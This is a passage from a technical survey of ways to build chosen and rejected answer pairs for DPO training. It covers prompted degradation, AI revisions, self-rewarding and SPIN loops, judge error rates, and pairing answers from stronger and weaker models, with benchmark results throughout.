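| Version compared with the full method | Full method won (%) | Full method lost (%) | Tied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers written under the same prompt | 53 | 24 | 23 |
| No score in the loss | 30 | 17 | 53 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 42 | 15 | 43 |
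| DPO on the dataset's human-labelled pairs | 45 | 34 | 21 |

The opposed prompts contributed more than the score did. These results come from one 7B model and one safety dataset, but they show how prompted pairs perform with DPO, which Yang and colleagues did not test.

### Making a good answer worse

Developers who already have a good answer can have a model make part of it worse and leave the rest unchanged, as in the pair with 366 and 364 days. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) includes a prompt for doing this to train reward models. The prompt names one attribute, such as accuracy, and lists the elements of the answer that affect it. The model must distort those elements, preserve everything else, check that the attribute is now much worse, and degrade the answer further if it isn't.

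With accuracy as the attribute, a pair could look like this:

- **Prompt:** Why does bread dough rise?
- **Chosen answer:** Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps.
- **Rejected answer:** Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and releases oxygen, which the gluten traps.

Other methods choose the fault from a list. In *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025), GPT-4o received a medical task, its input, a good output and a randomly chosen error type, and wrote a "marginally wrong" version of the output. This produced 130,852 DPO examples, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The twelve error types include factual inaccuracy and logical flaws, but also excessive length, excessive brevity and spelling errors, so a model trained on the whole set learns about style as well as medicine.

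*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual language model, degrades an answer repeatedly. Each prompt includes all the earlier versions and requires one new kind of damage, such as wrong dates, missing parts or poor organisation. Developers can widen the quality gap by choosing a later version as the rejected answer, which will usually increase the text distance too.

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) had each model rewrite good answers from UltraFeedback to include an error of correctness, an error of logic or a hallucination. They chose these types because language models often make such errors, and they wanted bad answers that were neither absurd nor almost right. To test the damaged answers in training, they used KTO, a loss that treats each answer as good or bad on its own and doesn't need pairs, so their results apply to DPO only by analogy.

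Across four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, training with the damaged answers gave average benchmark scores 1.8 to 4.5 points higher than training with UltraFeedback's ordinary rejected answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 47.2 to 56.5 with damaged answers but scored 46.8 with ordinary ones. Despite the higher averages, scores on some benchmarks were lower. Two of the seven scores come from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and Llama3-8B rose from 36.2 to 55.0 on one of them. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 61.0 with damaged answers and 62.8 with ordinary ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that poorly made errors may explain some of the declines.

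### Bad answers that nobody would write

A model prompted for a bad answer may exaggerate. One of the negative descriptions in RLCD was "simulating a really evil person," and the rejected answer about the damaging claim ends by cheerfully reminding the user that the internet never forgets. An ordinary assistant would almost never write such an answer, so training against it has little effect on the answers the policy writes. The policy can also learn to tell the two answers apart by tone alone.

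Small, realistic errors make a bad answer harder for a model to tell from a good one. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a pipeline that combines such errors with a check. A generator first writes an answer that meets every item on a list of criteria. Another prompt produces a plausible, well-written answer that breaks only certain items. The pipeline then checks both answers against the list, and a further prompt repairs any item that came out wrong while keeping the rest of the text. The check catches "bad" answers that are still good and those with unplanned errors.

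Very small edits can also make DPO fail. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes inserting errors into tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. DPO failed on the resulting pairs, in which the good and bad versions differed by only a few tokens.

### Making the policy's own answer slightly better

In Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), a method by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the policy answers a prompt normally, and a stronger model then revises that answer. The revision becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. Because the policy wrote the rejected answer while responding normally, it isn't an exaggerated example of a bad answer.

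The revision prompt begins "You are a teacher and your task is to minimally improve a student's answer." The reviser must make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and copy the parts it doesn't correct. It first explains what it will change. The final text must not hint that it is a revision, because such hints would appear only in chosen answers and the policy could learn to produce them. In one pair, the policy's answer gives the number of restaurants in Paris as two, and the revision corrects it to three, keeps the outline and improves other details.

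D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the policy and GPT-4 Turbo as the reviser. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four datasets, dropping outputs in the wrong format and revisions that changed the length too much.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Pairs | Jaccard similarity (%) | Character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 29,000 | 43 | 1,108 |
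| Judged on-policy | Better of two Llama answers | The other one | 32,000 | 39 | 1,258 |
| Judged off-policy | Better of two answers from other models | The other one | 29,000 | 18 | 1,203 |
| Stronger preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 29,000 | 24 | 1,607 |

They trained the policy on each dataset for 18 passes, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and tested it after every pass. The next table gives the change in points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, where the starting model scored 41.45 (June 2024) and 40.5 (August 2024). Each cell shows the best of the 18 results, with the mean of all 18 in brackets. APO-zero, a loss published with CLAIR, is designed to raise the probability of the chosen answer as well as lower that of the rejected one.

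| Dataset | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 (−1.68) | +5.05 (+2.77) | +7.65 (+2.93) | +5.95 (+4.39) |
| Judged on-policy | +4.00 (+0.56) | +5.20 (+2.71) | +4.65 (+0.02) | +5.35 (+2.19) |
| Judged off-policy | +1.10 (−0.74) | +4.30 (+2.85) | +0.80 (−1.99) | +4.65 (+1.26) |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 (−6.94) | −3.10 (−4.40) | −1.70 (−2.72) | −4.85 (−12.02) |

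Comparing CLAIR with "stronger preferred" is the fairest way to judge the effect of closeness, because in both datasets GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers and Llama the rejected ones. CLAIR did better with both losses and on both versions of the test. Supervised fine-tuning on only the answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch raised the best scores by 2.45 and 5.05 points, so the damage came from contrasting them with Llama's answers, from which they differed in many ways at once.

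The case for CLAIR over ordinary judging is weaker. With DPO, the best result from judged on-policy pairs beat CLAIR's best on both versions of MixEval-Hard, though by only 0.15 points on the August version. The judged pairs also raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate more, by 4.98 points against CLAIR's 2.65. CLAIR did better on MixEval-Hard only with APO-zero. That combination produced the paper's main result, a gain of 7.65 points that closes 45 percent of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo.

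Even this gain calls for some caution, because picking the best of 18 results on the test itself favours checkpoints that scored well by chance, and the sampling error of a single score is about 1.6 points on 988 questions. About half of the net gain came from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where the score rose from 34.3 to 49.2 percent. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, the score fell from 43.7 to 39.0 percent. After DPO on CLAIR pairs, Llama's answers were also 966 characters longer on average, even though the researchers had removed revisions with large changes in length.

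### When a model refuses to write the bad answer

A model trained to be harmless may refuse a harmful request even when the purpose is to create a rejected answer. If it refuses under both prompts, both answers are polite refusals, and training on the pair teaches the model almost nothing. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using LLaMA models without safety training. Liu and colleagues point out that the rejected answer only has to be worse than the chosen one, not dangerous, so a cautious model can still supply useful pairs. They also repeated their procedure on a model that had already been through it. The *Apertus* prompt starts with an explanation that the degraded answer is for training data, which may make a refusal less likely.

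Developers can also leave out the bad instruction and give the model special guidance only for the good answer. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Open Character Training* to give assistants a particular personality. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately harmful ones. One statement for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter."

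A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers with the constitution in its instructions. The model being trained wrote the rejected answers to the same prompts without the constitution. The trained models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The prompts came from LIMA, a small instruction dataset, and from new questions related to each constitution. Training used DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, a penalty on divergence from the reference model, and a small extra term that directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer.

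The rejected answers are on-policy, and the policy doesn't need an instruction to answer badly. But GLM wrote every chosen answer and the policy wrote every rejected one, so the pairs also reflect differences in style between the two models. Without a comparison in which GLM answers with no constitution, we can't tell how much of the change came from the principles and how much from GLM's style.

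After DPO, Maiya and colleagues had the trained model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then fine-tuned it on these texts. To test how firmly the persona held, they let the original model give a first reply in its usual voice, then had the trained model respond to "Tell me more." A separate classifier tried to identify the persona from the second reply. A higher F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1, means the persona was easier to recognise.

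| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The prompted pairs alone established a recognisable persona, and the second stage made it harder to dislodge. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the fully trained ones also kept their personas better than those that only had the constitution in their instructions. GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those of the instructed models in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama and 93 percent for Qwen, but only 57 percent for Gemma. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the chosen answers, so it may have favoured its own style.

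Maiya and colleagues report no notable loss of ability except with the harmful persona, whose constitution calls for subtly misleading advice. The chosen answers for this persona often contained deliberate mistakes, and Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 53.9 percent. But their figures show that Qwen's TruthfulQA score also fell, from 54.7 to about 47 or 48 percent, with both of the well-meaning personas they tested. That drop is several times larger than the standard error. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, rose by about 10 points.

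## How does a model build pairs from its own successive answers?

A model doesn't need a special instruction to produce a better and a worse answer. Sampling is random, so several answers to the same prompt already differ in quality. Developers can pair these answers, train on the pairs and repeat the process with the improved model:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
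2. Score them.
3. Pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, often the highest with the lowest.
4. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, using a frozen copy of the current model as the reference model.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

Researchers call this method iterative DPO. *LegalDrill* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning in small models, cites five studies from 2024 and 2025 that suggest the method improves reasoning.

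In the basic loop, the same model generates both answers, so they are on-policy when each round starts and the pairs don't reflect differences between two models. Replacing the reference model also resets every DPO margin to 0. $\beta$ then limits how far the policy moves within a round, but the loss doesn't limit how far it drifts from the original model over many rounds.

### The model as its own judge

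Early versions of the loop used a fixed external reward model to score answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model score its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. For every new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times. They averaged each answer's scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and dropped ties. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first round of DPO and 6,942 for the second.

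| Model | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings as a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 9.94 | 1,092 | 78.7 |
| After one round of DPO | 15.38 | 1,552 | 80.4 |
| After two rounds | 20.44 | 2,552 | 81.7 |

The final model beat Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval leaderboard of early 2024. But these win rates were not adjusted for length, and the answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have helped. A human evaluation also favoured the later models, though it covered only 50 instructions and the researchers rated the answers themselves.

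The model also became a better judge, but its agreement with human rankings rose by only 3 points over the two rounds. The examples of judging mattered more, since a model fine-tuned without them agreed with human rankings 65.1 percent of the time. Gains on mathematics and reasoning were small, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3 to 57.7 percent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

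### A fixed set of chosen answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, which builds pairs without a judge. SPIN takes the chosen answers from an existing fine-tuning dataset and has the current model write the rejected ones. The loss is the same as in DPO, with the previous round's model as the reference model.

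In one example, a user asks how most commuters travel in Southampton. The chosen answer, which comes from the dataset, acknowledges a lack of current data but gives buses as historically the most popular option. The starting model's answer puts the share who drive at 55 percent and includes three other precise figures, probably invented. After one round of training, the model's answer acknowledges a lack of recent statistics and gives public transport. This answer is much closer to the chosen one, so the next pair for this prompt has less to correct.

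The scores follow the same pattern, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. Chen and colleagues started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model and used 50,000 prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. It gained 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, and about 1 point in the last two combined. Training longer on the first round's pairs didn't improve the scores as much as training on newly generated pairs.

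Chen and colleagues show that, with perfect optimisation, each round would change the policy as follows:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of round $t$, and $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of answers in the dataset. Answers that are more common in the dataset than in the model's output tend to gain probability. Once the distributions match, the ratio is 1 for every answer and the policy stops changing, so the dataset limits how much the policy can improve. The dialogues in the dataset came from OpenAI's Turbo models, although Chen and colleagues call the answers human.

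The formula describes the exact optimum, and actual training stops well short of it. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for most of their training, which makes the exponent 10. At the optimum, an answer 1.2 times as common in the dataset as in the model's output would gain a factor of about 6 before rescaling, although a factor of 1.2 would be enough to match the dataset. They raised $\beta$ to 5 for the last round to keep training stable.

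SPIN doesn't always help. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B with different data. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate started at 8.73 and was 5.63, 7.09, 4.97 and 8.93 after successive rounds, a net gain of only 0.20 points after four rounds.

### Checking the final answer

For questions with a known answer, a program can supply the labels. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) samples several chains of reasoning for each question, then pairs one that ends in the correct answer with one that ends in a wrong answer. The labels don't depend on subjective judgment, but a chain can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

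The method also adds a term to the loss that rewards a higher probability for the chosen answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term. In the worked example from the first section, outcomes A and B had the same DPO loss, even though the chosen answer's log-probability rose to −36 in A and fell to −45 in B. The new term adds $36\alpha$ to the loss in A and $45\alpha$ in B, so training now favours A. According to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, this term was crucial, and the full method outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and standard DPO.

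Checking the final answer can't rank two correct solutions. In *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) instead estimated the quality of the steps. They restarted the model from intermediate points in its solutions and counted how often it reached the right answer. A reward model trained on these counts then scored whole solutions. Two correct solutions became a pair only if their scores differed by more than a set margin, which excluded the pairs whose ranking was least certain.

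On LogiQA-v2, a test of logical reasoning, a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model scored 45.5 percent. One round of DPO with right-and-wrong pairs raised this to 53.1, and adding the pairs of correct solutions raised it to 55.5. A second round raised it only to 57.3. One reason for the smaller gain may be that fewer pairs were available, since a question supplies a right-and-wrong pair only if the model's samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer.

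### Why the pairs become closer

When a model judges its own open-ended answers, the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers shrinks over successive rounds of training. DPO makes good answers more frequent and bad ones rarer, so the worst of several new answers improves along with the best, and often by more because it has more room to improve. Wang and colleagues measured this with Llama 3.1 8B over four rounds of self-rewarding training, using GPT-4o-mini to score the answers so that changes in the model's own judging couldn't affect the result. The average gap shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers became more alike.

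Wang and colleagues connect this to the two opposing terms in the DPO gradient. They derive the bound

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big\|\ \le\ C\,\|h_c-h_r\|$$

in which $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the model's internal representations of the two answers and $C$ is a number that depends on the pair. If the representations become nearly identical while $C$ stays moderate, the two terms almost cancel and the update approaches zero.

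A small quality gap alone doesn't make the gradient small. Two equally good answers in very different words can still produce a large gradient, and the pair starts the round with the usual weight of 0.5. The update then follows whatever differences the answers happen to have, so the pairs can stop providing useful information even while the gradient remains large.

Wang and colleagues report that the length-controlled win rate rose in each of the four rounds, from 8.73 to 13.29, 17.00, 17.54 and 19.92. The gains were smaller in the last two rounds, so training slowed down, though they describe the result as a collapse.

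### Pairing answers from earlier and later models

Wang and colleagues keep the chosen and rejected answers different by drawing on models from different stages of training. In each round, the current model and the original fine-tuned model write seven answers each, and the current model scores them all. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one. As training progresses, the rejected answer will more often come from the original model.

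They train a temporary model on these pairs and have it write seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces the chosen answer, while the rejected answer stays the same. They then discard the temporary model and train the current model on the updated pairs. Each round requires two training runs, so they compare two rounds of their method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

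| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Rounds | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0 | 8.73 | 5.96 | 1,324 |
| Self-rewarding | 4 | 19.92 | 19.69 | 1,882 |
| With rejected answers from the original model | 4 | 25.73 | 29.06 | not given |
| With chosen answers from the temporary model as well | 2 | 27.94 | 29.44 | 2,063 |

Most of the improvement came from the rejected answers. With four training runs in each case, taking them from the original model raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.8 points, and using the temporary model raised it by another 2.2.

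As the policy improves, however, it becomes less likely to write anything like the older answers, so the rejected side of the pair becomes more off-policy. The original model also writes shorter answers, so the labels can favor longer answers. This may explain why the ordinary win rate for Llama 3.2 3B rose from 3.42 with self-rewarding to 8.20 with the new method, while the length-controlled rate barely changed, from 3.37 to 3.41. The length-controlled rate did rise for larger models, from 21.53 to 34.01 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 35.57 to 38.70 for Llama 3.1 70B.

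Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a separate judge model. Its 6-billion-parameter version gave results similar to self-judging, while the 13-billion-parameter version improved both methods.

### How often a judge picks the wrong answer

A better judge matters more as the answers become closer in quality. Suppose a judge's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of $s$. If the errors for two answers are independent and normally distributed, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. For a true quality gap of $d$, the probability of the wrong label is

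$$P(\text{wrong label})=\Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses a ten-point scale and an error of 1 point.

| True quality gap (points) | Wrong labels (%) | Average push in the right direction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 97 |
| 2 | 8 | 84 |
| 1 | 24 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 47 | 6 |

The last column shows how much of the initial DPO update remains after the wrong labels cancel some of the right ones. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, $1-2e$ of the update remains. A ninefold fall in the gap, say from 1.8 points to 0.2, would raise the share of wrong labels from 10 to 44 percent and cut the remaining update from 80 to 11 percent.

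Averaging three independent scores for each answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, reduces the share of wrong labels at a gap of 1 point from 24 to 11 percent. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers.

Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one adds another error, because the judge tends to have overrated the first and underrated the second. If seven answers are equally good and the judge's error is 1 point, noise alone will make the highest and lowest scores differ by 2.7 points on average.

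### Rubrics and a limit on length

A more recent method tries to make the quality gap clearer while limiting one incidental difference. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, had one model write the questions, the answers and the scoring criteria. Their method is called POP. It starts with a document, such as a medical article, and builds each pair as follows:

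1. The model reads the document and writes a question with a reference answer.
2. Without the document, it writes 32 answers to the question.
3. With the document available again, it writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria that should separate good answers from bad ones.
4. It grades every answer from 0 to 2 on each criterion, and the weighted average becomes the answer's score.
5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The researchers discard the pair if the scores are equal or the lengths differ by more than 100 words.

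Huang and colleagues want the two answers in a pair to differ a lot in quality and little in irrelevant features, and they cite the DCRM paper for this aim. Their limit on irrelevant differences applies only to length, so two answers can meet it without having a sentence in common.

They ran one round of DPO on two versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, one with only its initial training and one already tuned to follow instructions.

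| Test | Initial training only, before → after | Instruction-tuned, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 500 questions | 26.71 → 29.64 | 40.35 → 41.12 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.31 → 44.31 | 59.82 → 62.64 |
| IFEval, checkable instructions | 31.79 → 36.72 | 70.30 → 72.34 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.26 → 16.20 | 50.08 → 53.78 |

All eight scores rose modestly. Fine-tuning the less-trained model on the reference answers gave a slightly better IFEval score, 37.46. The main ablations changed the rubric, the judge and the access to documents but kept the length limit, so they don't show how much the limit contributed. A single round also can't show whether the limit would keep answers from growing longer over time.

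Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics and score the same medical answers. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.34 with those of the less-trained Qwen model. But on just the highest and lowest answers, the two models agreed on the order in 85 percent of pairs, counting ties as agreement. A weak judge can therefore produce mostly correct labels when the answers differ enough in quality.

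The size of the gap was much less reliable. Qwen's scores for the chosen and rejected answers differed by 1.28 points on average, while GPT-4o-mini's differed by about 0.4. Selecting extreme scores would exaggerate the gap in this way, but the two models also used different rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini makes errors too.

### Longer and less varied answers

Repeating the loop can also amplify a small bias. If a judge slightly favours longer answers, the chosen answers will be longer on average, and DPO will make the model write more. In the next round the answers are longer, and the judge again favours the longer ones. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, average length grew by 42 percent in the first round of DPO and by 64 percent in the second. Wang and colleagues' self-rewarding model also wrote more after every round, but its length-controlled win rate more than doubled, so longer answers don't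 account for the whole improvement.

SPIN has no judge to favour long answers, and its chosen answers stay the same in every round. In Wang and colleagues' test, the average answer length after each round was 1,712, 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404 characters, with no steady growth. The swings could mean that each round overshot the length of the dataset's answers.

Self-judging can also make answers less varied. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified form in which the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current model, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy from the first section gives

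$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Each round makes probable answers more probable, whether or not they are better. Suppose only two answers are possible, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and $\beta$ is 1. The first answer's probability rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two, and 96 percent after three. With $\beta$ at 0.1, it would reach 99 percent after a single round. In real training, the range of answers may not narrow this quickly, because a judge that reads the answers can prefer an unusual one.

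Wang and colleagues attribute the growing similarity between their chosen and rejected answers to this kind of narrowing. They base that explanation on earlier studies of reinforcement learning, and they measured only this similarity, not the variety of all the model's answers.

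## What is gained by pairing answers from a stronger and a weaker model?

When the model being trained writes both answers, the answers become more similar as it improves. Developers can avoid this by taking the answers from two other models, one stronger than the other, whose difference in ability stays the same throughout training. They can also generate the whole dataset once and use it to train several policies.

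### Judging a pool or trusting the stronger model

One way to build such pairs is to collect answers from many models and have a judge rank them. For the UltraFeedback dataset, four models from a larger pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4 scored the answers. In 2023 Hugging Face used this dataset to train Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, it used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three.

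The developers of Tülu 3 did much the same with 271,000 prompts, using answers from models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B and GPT-4o as the judge. The labels alone cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025).

The other way is to skip the judge and always prefer the stronger model's answer. Intel's Orca pairs, another dataset from 2023, prefer answers from OpenAI's models to those of Llama 2 13B. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) justify this rule by the roughly $150,000 it would have cost to have GPT-4 label 5 million examples. They relied instead on published AlpacaEval results, in which GPT-4 beat ChatGPT in 83.5 percent of comparisons and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, in 95.3 percent. ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4 percent. The rule therefore mislabels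 some pairs, but fewer when one model is much stronger than the other.

### DPO compared with more fine-tuning

To test whether adding weaker answers works better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers alone, Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on ChatGPT's answers to 52,000 instructions. They then continued training, either by fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers or by using DPO on pairs with GPT-4's answer as the preferred one and InstructGPT's as the rejected one. The table gives the win rates over the starting model on AlpacaEval and on the 218 prompts of the WizardLM test, as judged by GPT-4.

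| Further training | AlpacaEval (%) | WizardLM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pass of fine-tuning | 65.1 | 71.3 |
| One pass of DPO | 70.4 | 66.2 |
| Three passes of fine-tuning | 72.8 | 64.4 |
| Three passes of fine-tuning, then one of DPO | 77.3 | 80.6 |

After a single pass, which method is better depends on the test. The last two rows are stronger evidence for DPO. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers had converged after three passes, yet DPO still improved both scores using the same answers, so the new information came from contrasting them with InstructGPT's.

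The result partly held for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on GPT-4 outputs. With more fine-tuning, its AlpacaEval win rate over ChatGPT went from 50.8 to 50.4 percent, while DPO raised it to 55.0 percent. On WizardLM, both methods reached 51.0 percent. These win rates are not adjusted for answer length, and GPT-4 tends to write longer answers than InstructGPT, so some of DPO's advantage may come from longer answers.

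The pairs also contained differences that had little to do with quality. When Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for PPO, the resulting policy won no comparisons. It answered a request for a vegan recipe with gibberish, which the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a sensible recipe. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. A model trained with DPO on the same pairs gave coherent answers.

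Xu and colleagues also compared pairings, this time starting from the original LLaMA-7B. Preferring GPT-4's answers to InstructGPT's gave an AlpacaEval win rate of 59.6 percent over the ChatGPT-tuned model. Preferring GPT-4's to ChatGPT's gave 56.0 percent, and preferring ChatGPT's to InstructGPT's gave 48.6 percent. They attribute the success of the GPT-4 and InstructGPT pairs, which had the widest gap in quality, to having few wrong labels. That can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT and InstructGPT are further apart than GPT-4 and ChatGPT, yet their pairs did worst. The quality of the chosen answers probably mattered too.

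### From easy pairs to hard ones

Xu and colleagues call a pair easy when the two models differ greatly in ability and hard when the difference is smaller. Their main curriculum starts with easy pairs, in which GPT-4's answer is preferred to InstructGPT's. Over one pass through the data, the probability of drawing a hard pair, in which ChatGPT's answer is preferred to InstructGPT's, rises steadily from 0 to 1. The next table compares this order with its reverse and with training on easy pairs alone.

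| Order of pairs | AlpacaEval, against ChatGPT-tuned LLaMA (%) | WizardLM, against ChatGPT-tuned LLaMA (%) | AlpacaEval, against GPT-4-tuned LLaMA (%) | WizardLM, against GPT-4-tuned LLaMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 70.4 | 66.2 | 58.7 | 51.9 |
| Easy to hard | 72.5 | 71.3 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Hard to easy | 68.8 | 74.1 | 56.8 | 47.4 |

Training on easy pairs and then hard ones beat training on easy pairs alone in all four comparisons, but the AlpacaEval gains of 1 or 2 points are about the size of the sampling error. The reverse order gave the best result in one column. A second curriculum kept GPT-4 as the source of the chosen answers and switched the source of the rejected answers from InstructGPT to ChatGPT. It lowered the first AlpacaEval score to 67.3 and raised the first WizardLM score to 75.0. These results are weak evidence for any particular order. In the main curriculum,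 the chosen answers also get worse as the pairs get harder, so difficulty is not the only thing that changes.

### Learning from two weak answers

In these experiments, the chosen answers came from much better models than the policy. Geng and colleagues argue that this isn't necessary. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a model can improve by learning from the quality gap, or "delta", between two answers, even if both are worse than what it would write itself. The hypothesis predicts that fine-tuning on the chosen answers will harm the model, or at best not help, while DPO on the pairs will train it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

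The first test of this idea used a property that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

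Fine-tuning moved the model towards using three headings, as its examples did. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs don't show when more stops being better. A model trained on such pairs can therefore surpass both answers, but it can also take a preferred trait too far.

The effect was much smaller for general quality. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers over the smaller model's. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Training with the labels reversed lowered the average to 63.2, and fine-tuning the larger model on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

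Another experiment used only UltraFeedback answers from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the chosen answers lowered its average score from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 59.0. For the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

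In the largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the pool of strong models used to make Tülu 3's preference pairs. They kept the prompts and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter starting model, but took each chosen answer from one small model and each rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family. This gave about 265,000 pairs without a judge. When the model that produced the chosen answers had 3 billion parameters, generating all the answers took about 6 percent of the original computation.

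| Training pairs | Chosen writer's own average | Policy's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models | 63.0 |

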